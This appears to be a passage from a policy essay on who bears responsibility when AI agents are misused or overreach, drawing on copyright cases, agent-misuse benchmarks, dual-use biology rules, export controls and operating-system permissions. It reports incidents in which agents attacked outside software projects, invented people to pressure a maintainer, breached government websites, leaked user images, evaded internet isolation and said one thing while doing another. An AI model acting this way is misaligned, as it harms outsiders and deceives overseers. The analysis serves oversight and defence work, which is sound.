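Courts faced the same problem with copying machines. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because buyers used it to copy broadcasts without permission. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It borrowed a rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that some buyers use to infringe a patent. Selling a copying device does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringements if the device is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses".

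The test for the maker concerns the product, not the maker's attitude. Sony surely knew that some buyers would infringe, but that general knowledge wasn't enough to make it liable. For users, the Court had to ask whether particular kinds of copying were lawful. It found that the recorder had a substantial lawful use, because recording a programme at home to watch later was fair use and some copyright owners didn't object to it.

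*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free software for sharing files directly between users' computers. The studios' evidence suggested that about 90% of the files on offer were copyrighted. The lower courts, relying on *Sony*, had ruled for the software companies because the programs also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a device with the object of promoting infringement, shown by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement", even if the device has lawful uses.

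The maker's purpose matters here, and the Court found evidence of it in the companies' conduct. They had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for infringement. They had made no attempt to filter copyrighted files, and they sold advertising, so heavier use brought them more money. The Court added that failing to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent. The inducement rule also requires that a user actually infringed, which was hardly in doubt here.

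*Sony* and *Grokster* are copyright decisions, so neither settles who is responsible when an agent breaks into a network. But they do separate whether the owner misused a product from whether the vendor shares the blame, two questions that debates about AI often treat as one. Case B is misuse by the owner regardless of what the vendor did. Whether the vendor shares the blame depends on other facts. A general agent would easily pass the *Sony* test because nearly all its uses are lawful. Under the *Grokster* approach, it would matter whether the vendor had advertised the agent as a way into other people's networks.

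One part of the reasoning in *Sony* applies poorly to hosted agents. The Court noted that, on the evidence before it, Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. A company that hosts an agent stays in contact with every user, can examine what the agent does, and can quickly close an account. A developer that publishes a model's weights is much more like Sony.

### Is safety a property of the model?

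Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay in 2024 called *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who asked for it, why, and what happens to it afterwards.
2. The model usually lacks this information, and someone with bad intentions can withhold it or lie.
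3. Restrictions built into the model will therefore either block many legitimate users or fail to stop determined adversaries.
4. So the main defences against misuse should be placed elsewhere, at the points where an attack would do its damage.

One example is a phishing email, whose text may look just like a bank's ordinary message to customers. The link makes it an attack, and the sender can add that later. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse the bank, whereas an email provider can check where the link leads.

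Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion about the fourth step. He considers guardrails modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, so he recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that regulations built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only once agents are in use.

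The argument is strong for text but somewhat weaker for agents. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends the email with a link to the page has access to both parts of the attack, so it has more evidence of misuse than a chatbot that only drafts a paragraph. But a careful criminal can limit that evidence by dividing the job among several agents, so that each handles a piece that looks innocent.

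Another reply is that models behave differently in the same circumstances. In an AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. One tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and two others never did. The setting can't explain that difference. Safety also depends on the user and the setting, but we can still compare how safely models behave. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still maintain that a safer model won't stop a user who intends harm.

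Their argument is mainly about misuse and shouldn't be applied to overreach. In a 2023 essay, they wrote that training a model to behave well protects against accidental harm but not deliberate harm. If so, how well a model is trained matters a lot in case D, even if it matters little in case B.

### A benchmark that writes the malice into the task

Anyone measuring how readily agents assist with misuse has to deal with the second step of that argument. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) removes the doubt by using "explicitly malicious" tasks and deliberately excluding dual-use tasks, which could serve good or bad ends. Its 110 tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and self-harm, and variations bring the total to 440.

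In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so no real order is placed. Ordinary code does most of the scoring by checking whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for a passport. An agent that agrees to a harmful task but carries it out badly scores poorly, which matters because some jailbreaks make a model compliant but incompetent.

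Each task also has a harmless version on the same topic. In the harmless version of the forgery task, the user reports a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent can complete the harmless version but not the original, it probably refused the original rather than lacked the ability to do it. The benchmark deals only with malicious users, and Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish it from tests of prompt injection and from tests in which a well-meaning user's agent causes an accident.

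According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without any jailbreak, and 73% with a simple, general-purpose one. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026 the same review compared twelve models on four benchmarks that covered direct misuse, prompt injection and misaligned goals. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.10, no better than chance. A model that does well at refusing malicious users may do badly at something else, so one test can't establish that a model is "safe" in general. This result gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, though it also fits the view that models have several separate safety properties.

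AgentHarm's tasks are clearly harmful, which limits what it can measure. Real criminals seldom state their intent, and the owner in case B could give the agent a list of addresses and ask for a password check. An agent might refuse every task in AgentHarm and still carry out that request. So although a high score for harmful completion is a bad sign, a low score is only mildly reassuring.

### Harm that nobody intended

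An agent can do harm without a malicious user. Sehwag and colleagues gave agents a choice between two tools that would finish the same job, one safe and one harmful. The researchers warned the agents against the harmful tool and explained its consequences. They then made the safe tool return errors repeatedly and added pressure such as deadlines or shrinking resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in about 16% of cases when the tool had an alarming name and in 59% when it had a bland one, although the warnings were the same.

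UK AISI saw this behaviour outside a simulation in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to find protected data in a practice network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total.

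In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agent had not escaped from anything. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deception. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its proper scope, but it behaved the same way in runs where it had what it needed.

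UK AISI contrasts this with deliberate misuse and describes it as unintended action beyond an agent's authorised scope, which is overreach. The people running the test wanted the agent to attack a practice network, and the agent attacked someone else in order to do so.

The follow-up study by Järviniemi and colleagues suggests that ignorance was not the whole explanation. They resumed the incident from just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 carried on in every run, even after 16 such edits. When asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models showed the same mismatch between what they said and what they did. The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", since its bad arguments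 always supported continuing.

In the 100 new scenarios, the rates of attempted delivery of malicious code were as follows.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were made up, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may account for part of their improvement. Models can also score zero for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly treated the attack as harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

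### OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026

OpenAI's incidents arose from more ordinary work. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during training and evaluation in June. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that the agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but not into anyone's medical records. The government did not learn of the breach for almost three months.

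Three days before the apology, OpenAI had disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The data included images that people had uploaded, which the agents posted in 53 cases. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) adds that agents had also read US Census data and reposted Securities and Exchange Commission data, and that OpenAI had paused training during a review it expected to last months.

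Earlier that month, news had emerged that agents had left messages for one another on public websites while working on a test. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, describes this as closer to spam than to hacking, but against the test's instructions. It is unclear what to call such an event or who should be told about it. OpenAI, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional breach.

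### Can an agent go rogue if nobody set a limit?

Much of the press and some officials called these agents "rogue". A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), for example, referred to its agents "going rogue". In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI's agents had done things that were unexpected but not restricted. The company had set them to collect data, and when they had difficulty, they used whatever means were available. OpenAI could have told them not to hack, and apparently didn't. Higgins thinks calling the agents "rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its software.

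He is right about the responsibility, since an agent's overreach doesn't excuse the people who set it running. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) makes the same point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It lists the decisions that OpenAI's staff had made, such as how to supervise an untried model and how soon to restart it after a partial repair.

His factual claim holds for some incidents and not for others. In the Hugging Face case, a technical report from OpenAI states that the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". The agents that left messages for one another were also not allowed to post on the web during their test, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. Other incidents fall in between. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*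 (2026) adds a fourth break-in to the three the company disclosed in July. In all four, the models were told that they had no internet access. This was false information rather than a prohibition, and it may have made real targets look like part of the exercise.

Even if a company sets no limit, someone else may have. The Medicare portal was not open to the public, and its operators had security measures to keep outsiders out. Those restrictions applied to anyone who came to the site, whether or not OpenAI had set its own. Similarly, an employee sent to fetch a document from another firm could not justify climbing in through a window by saying that the boss hadn't prohibited it.

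OpenAI changed its wording on this point. Its September apology used the phrase "not authorised to". A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary committee that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". The later wording is a weaker admission, because an agent does many things that nobody directed it to do, and most of them are why people use agents.

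"Overreach" is the more useful word because it covers any action that the agent's principals had not approved or had no right to approve, even if nobody had prohibited it. "Rogue" might be kept for agents that get around a limit they have been given. The difference matters for prevention because Higgins's remedy, telling the agents not to do it, works only if they comply. Järviniemi and colleagues tried something similar. With the 16 edits in place, they added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out attacking, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. The instruction made a large difference, but a company that relied on it alone would still have had an attack in about one run in eight.

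## How dual-use research policy draws the line

Governments have regulated biology and chemistry for decades without being able to define misuse as a list of bad actions. An experiment that helps design a vaccine may also show someone how to make a disease worse. Officials call such work dual-use research because the same knowledge has both good and bad uses.

Policymakers have used three tests to decide what to allow in dual-use research. A purpose test depends on what the holder of a material intends to do with it. A list test depends on whether the material or experiment appears on a published list. A foresight test depends on what informed people would expect others to be able to do with the results.

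### Purpose in the weapons conventions

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each member state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease. The convention has no list of forbidden microbes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes a similar approach, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

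The same substance can therefore be lawful in one setting and a weapon in another. Doctors treat muscle spasms by injecting botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a state that fills a bomb with it breaks the convention. The test is the holder's purpose, so nobody has to decide what chlorine itself is for. Having to answer that question about general tools made the designer's purpose a poor guide to their misuse.

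The criterion also covers substances that nobody has thought to list. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. No Novichok was then on the convention's schedules of chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but using one as a weapon already breached the convention. Member states added Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

Nobody can observe a purpose, so both treaties use the types and quantities of material as evidence of it. A clinic needs only minute doses of botulinum toxin, so a government with a large store would need to explain why. The chemical convention also caps each country's total holdings of the most dangerous chemicals at one tonne, and its inspectors visit factories. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001. A purpose test is weak against a government that lies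 if nobody can check the evidence. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the biological convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years, partly behind civilian institutes.

### Lists of experiments and pathogens

Almost all university research passes a test based on the researchers' purpose, because they mean no harm. Governments worry more about what others might do with the results.

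In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that experts review seven kinds of experiment before they begin. The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
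- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species it infects;
- help it to escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone to turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon.

These categories describe effects, so they apply to any microbe. The US government's 2012 and 2014 policies narrowed them by adding a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. A project needed closer assessment only if it used something on that list and might have one of seven listed effects, most of which came from the Fink report. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded, and the 2014 policy added duties for universities and other institutions.

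A biologist can check a list of 15 names in a minute, and two biologists will usually get the same answer. But a new danger starts out unlisted, and adding it can be difficult. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes this problem in a separate programme that licenses laboratories to handle listed pathogens. Health officials told the auditors that adding SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would have burdened clinics with extra reports and inspections while they were diagnosing and treating patients. By law, their department could waive those requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days.

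### What can researchers "reasonably anticipate"?

The foresight test dates from 2007, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, proposed a definition of "dual use research of concern". It covered research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The later policies used a similar definition, limited to significant threats.

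The word "directly" matters because nearly any finding in biology could eventually contribute to harm. The researcher's good intentions make no difference. Reviewers judge by what people knew at the time, so a later surprise doesn't show that the original judgement was wrong.

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, the lists determined which projects were examined, and reviewers then decided whether each one met the definition. This reduced the number of difficult judgements, but it also meant that nobody had to apply the definition to a dangerous experiment with an unlisted pathogen.

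### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The tests proved hard to apply to research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the virus that could pass between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

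The work would have passed a test based on purpose, because the researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic and what warning signs to look for. But it would have fallen under the Fink report's categories, since it concerned both how a pathogen spreads and which species it infects. Those categories were still only a recommendation, and no policy required anyone to apply them before the experiments began.

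NSABB reached different conclusions the two times it applied the foresight test. In December 2011 it advised the journals to leave out details that might let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within months. The new information may have made the reversal reasonable, but a third of those voting on Fouchier's paper disagreed with their colleagues after considering the same evidence.

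The board also reviewed the work only after the viruses had been made, so it could advise only on what to publish. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments until January 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that in February 2013 the government issued new rules for research with H5N1 and other pathogens. From then on, American policy focused on funding decisions, which are made before an experiment starts.

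### Four projects in seven years

In October 2014 the U.S. government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The framework that replaced the pause in 2017 covered research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens made more transmissible or virulent that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The framework excluded disease surveillance, vaccine production and pathogens found in nature.

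An agency that wanted to fund such a project had to refer it to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services. The group applied eight criteria, one of which was that there be no feasible and equally effective way to answer the same question at less risk. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

The group reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, the public record kept by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the process. In 2018 the group accepted, with changes, two bird flu projects from before the pause. It found the riskiest parts of the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed, and NIH did not fund those parts. GAO's account of the 2019 project differs slightly. It says the group accepted the project with extra safeguards and NIH then funded a version that used other methods. In both accounts, the work to enhance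 a pathogen did not go ahead.

According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the 15 listed pathogens and toxins each year. Four is small by comparison, but the two numbers don't give a rate of missed cases, because most work with dangerous pathogens doesn't make them more dangerous.

In 2023 the auditors found that the framework had no standard for its central phrase, "reasonably anticipated". One expert told them that some readers might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help. The agency that proposed to fund a project also decided whether to refer it to the review group, so a narrow reading of the phrase would have kept projects from review without anyone outside knowing.

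NIH officials replied that the criteria were clear and adequate. The auditors took it as a sign of unclear criteria that the NIH institute that made all the referrals needed written guidance. That institute told its staff to err on the side of inclusion, but its procedures also let researchers avoid a referral by removing or changing the risky work. If many did, the framework prevented more than its four cases suggest. Nobody has published a count of such changes, so it's impossible to tell from the number of referrals whether the foresight test worked.

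### From the 2024 policy to the ban of 2026

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined the two systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it had one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It also supplied the missing standard by defining an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome they thought possible but highly unlikely did not qualify.

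People on both sides of the argument liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus for clarity but thought it revealed too little to the public. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist among those who had warned against impeding useful virus research, also welcomed it but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

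On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts and favoured restrictions, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

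| Policy | What brings a project under it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed pathogens or toxins, together with one of seven listed effects | The funding agency and, from the 2014 policy, the research institution |
| 2017 | A pathogen with pandemic potential that someone expects to enhance | The funding agency, advised by the HHS group if it refers the project |
| 2026 | Any pathogen or biological toxin, one of seven listed outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Nobody may fund "dangerous" projects; the funding agency decides on "potentially" dangerous ones after an independent review |

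The new policy is described in its own text as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It drops the list of pathogens, but its seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects of 2012. The larger change is that research that matches one of these outcomes can now be banned instead of reviewed.

The policy defines banned research as research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. "Seeks" refers to purpose, "achieves" to results and "substantial risk" to foresight, so a project can fail on any of them. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome is in a separate class, which an agency may fund after the independent body has confirmed that it isn't the banned kind. The policy keeps the 2024 standard of non-trivial likelihood to define "have the potential", but it doesn't define "substantial risk",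 the term that separates a ban from a review. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm, so even the ban may depend on a judgement about benefits.

Supporters of the policy have a reasonable case. Some experiments could cause a pandemic if a pathogen escaped, and GAO found broad agreement about the risks but no agreement on how far such research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. A funding agency no longer decides alone whether its own project needs outside review, and the outside review body can audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared free of concern. The policy covers a new pathogen from the day someone discovers it. It states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products.

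The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but says the policy's categories are so broad that stopping research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather invest in safer laboratories and training. Lipsitch and Gronvall both praised the 2024 policy but criticised the new one. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, and Gronvall thinks its purpose is to chill infectious disease research in general.

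The 2025 suspensions give some support to the worry that the policy is too broad. Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

It is too early to judge how the 2026 tests work in practice. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still lists the research NIH paused as on hold until that guidance is issued. ASPR has posted no reviews by the new body.

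The policy is less strict about computer-based research. Researchers may use software, including AI, to design new forms of a pathogen, unless a foreign country or institution "of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in this area rather than ban it.

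### The export control that caught security researchers

Governments have also tried a list test on software. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls relating to "intrusion software". Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and human rights groups wanted these exports to require a licence.

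The definition required intrusion software to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It also required the software either to extract or change data, or to alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside.

Members controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, partly so that people wouldn't need a licence to carry an infected laptop abroad. The controls were meant to cover spyware companies' products while letting researchers share malware samples freely.

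Security researchers replied that the definition described their own tools. A penetration tester's software also has to get past protections and run instructions on someone else's machine. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary defensive techniques, such as repairing a program while it runs, also change the program's execution path. The phrase "standard execution path" has the same weakness as Dullien's intended machine, because applying it requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

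The control on technology caused even more trouble. A useful bug report often explains how to exploit the bug, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Sending the report to a colleague or vendor in another country could then be an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. The department received hundreds of mostly critical comments and did not put the proposal into force.

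The control had some success. The European Union had adopted it by the start of 2015, and security research there continued. In 2016 Italy used its licensing powers to withdraw Hacking Team's general export permission, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside Europe. Some of the alarm was about the American proposal, which was stricter than the text the members had agreed on.

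In December 2017 the members revised the text. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and defined disclosure as communicating with the people responsible for fixing a flaw in order to fix it. They replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control". They also exempted certain software for delivering updates, provided it works only when the owner or operator of the receiving machine authorises it.

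The members corrected a list of technical features by adding criteria for purpose, recipient and the owner's consent. The same facts distinguish the audit in case A from the attack in case B. An exporter can document these facts when it applies for a licence, but an agent may have only the user's word for them.

### What carries over to AI agents

Agents may be too fast for this kind of oversight. The new American review body has up to 90 days to consider a project, or 30 in urgent cases. An agent that takes ten actions a minute takes 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If a list flagged only one action in a hundred for review, a human reviewer would still receive 48 requests a day from that agent.

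A biosafety committee approves a project and attaches conditions, then leaves the researcher to carry out thousands of steps without asking about each one. A company could handle its agent's riskier jobs the same way. For example, someone could approve the audit in case A once, with a list of machines and an end date, and ordinary software could enforce those terms. This suits jobs that people can describe beforehand, but it is less useful for open-ended requests, where there is no plan yet to approve.

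The 2012 and 2014 policies use a list that is easy to check to select the cases that need careful judgement. That approach is probably worth copying too, although it would miss harm that an AI agent does with a tool nobody thought to list.

The 2026 American rules also cover research that changes after it begins. A researcher whose project may have become the banned kind must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The owner in case D would have wanted something similar when the agent found the machine locked. The agent would have to stop before its next action, because at ten actions a minute it could take another 14,400 in those 24 hours.

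Such duties rely on the researcher to recognise the problem and report it honestly. A scientist who fails to do so can lose federal funding for up to five years, which is a strong reason to be careful. An agent has no career to protect, and what Claude Mythos 5 said about attacking an outsider poorly predicted what it did. An agent's declaration that its work is harmless therefore deserves less weight than a scientist's. The random audits are better suited to agents, because an agent's actions leave a log that a company can easily sample.

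Quantities are harder to use as evidence for AI agents. A weapons programme needs equipment, buildings and materials that an inspector may be able to see, whereas any user can type "these are our own machines". Some of what an agent does can still be counted, such as the machines it scans, the records it copies or the money it sends. When one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 machines, the number alone was a sign that something had gone wrong. The number doesn't help in Case B, because an attack on a competitor's ten machines is no larger than an audit of the company's own ten. To tell them apart, the agent or its vendor would need evidence of who owns the machines, or some way to infer what the user intends.

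Dual-use policy offers almost no guidance on case C. Policymakers worried that outsiders would misapply a scientist's results, and they had no reason to plan for a stranger taking control of an experiment halfway through by sending a letter.

Each of these rules depends on someone having leverage over the person doing the work. The American policies mostly work through federal funding, and the U.S. Government only "strongly" encourages laboratories without it to follow equivalent procedures. A vendor has similar leverage over the users of an agent it hosts, but not over anyone who runs a downloaded model.

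## Permission by capability and the design of operating-system privileges

A program can't open a file or send a message by itself. It has to send a request to the operating system, which can deny it without any information about the program's purpose. Capability-based permission for agents works the same way, by limiting what an agent can access or do.

The word "capability" has two meanings. AI developers use it for what a model is able to do, such as finding a flaw in a program. In operating systems, it is a kind of token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names. A model may be able to write the command that deletes a database without holding a token for any database. Using "ability" for the first meaning and "capability token" for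 the second avoids confusion.

### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described a matrix that could represent almost every protection scheme then in use. Each row is a "domain", a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, and each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. Part of the matrix for the company with the agent might look like this:

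| | Payroll file | Delivery spreadsheet | Backup server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's account | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, log in |
| Agent | read* | read, write | log in |
| Supplier's program | nothing | read | nothing |

If the supplier's program tries to read the payroll file, the system looks up the cell and denies the request. The program can't pose as the agent because the system attaches the sender's identity to each request, but the text in a language model's context has no equivalent protection.

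The matrix can change. A domain with "owner" access to an object can give other domains rights to it. The asterisk is Lampson's copy flag, which lets a domain pass on a right it holds, so the agent could let the supplier's program read the payroll file. Lampson wanted the flag to be optional because a program that still has bugs might otherwise be "wantonly giving away access to objects". That is also a good reason to remove the flag from an agent that strangers can influence.

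The agent has the same right to log in to the backup server in cases A, C and D, because the matrix does not record its reason for logging in.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it more compactly. They can store each column with its object as an access control list, which records who may use the object, or each row with its program as a set of capability tokens.

### Ambient authority and capability tokens

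Most computers today mainly use access control lists. A program that someone starts can usually open by name any file that person can open. These standing rights, which the program uses without specifying on whose behalf, are called its ambient authority. They caused the problem with Hardy's compiler.

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capability tokens, which each give a program permission to use a specific resource. When a user gives a file-copying program two file names, the program needs permission to open files by name, and it normally has that permission for all the user's files. With capabilities, the user's command shell could instead open the two files and hand the program the open connections, so the program could copy the file without permission to open anything else.

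*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common belief that access-control lists and capability tokens are formally equivalent. Lecture slides from Purdue University explain that both can represent the same fixed matrix of permissions but differ in how that matrix changes. With tokens, a program can use only the objects for which it has received a token, and the token also specifies which object the program should use.

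Suppose the company's agent holds only a token for the delivery spreadsheet while it reads the supplier's document. The document may contain an instruction to scan the company's machines, but the agent has no token for any of them. The protection is much weaker if the agent still holds tokens from that morning's audit. Which token a language model uses depends on everything in its context, including the supplier's text, so holding many tokens is not much safer than ambient authority. Tokens therefore need to be combined with least privilege, so that the agent holds only those its current job needs.

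### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

A company might want to know whether the supplier's program could ever gain permission to read the payroll file through some series of permitted changes to the matrix. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no procedure can answer this kind of question correctly for every protection system.

In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. The proof turns the matrix into a general-purpose computer:

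1. Take any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
2. Represent each square of the tape by a row and column of the matrix, and each symbol by a right in the cell where they meet.
3. Write a command for each move the machine can make. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new row and column.
4. Add a command that gives away the right in question only if the machine stops.

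A procedure that could always tell whether the right will leak could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but an engineer can still prove that a particular system is safe. A general checker is also possible for systems whose commands can't create rows or columns, because there are then only finitely many matrices to examine. Agents that start other agents and open new accounts do create rows and columns, which is what makes the general problem hard.

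*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't see sensitive data but can approve someone else's request to see it. It also describes how permissions that look harmless individually can add up to a serious risk. Someone who reviews each permission separately could miss both problems.

### Root, permission screens and file pickers

Unix systems traditionally have an account called root that can bypass nearly every permission check. A program that needed one of root's powers had to get all of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) mentions tools such as sudo, which let an ordinary user borrow higher privileges for a particular task. This leaves less time for something to go wrong, but the user often still borrows all of root's privileges.

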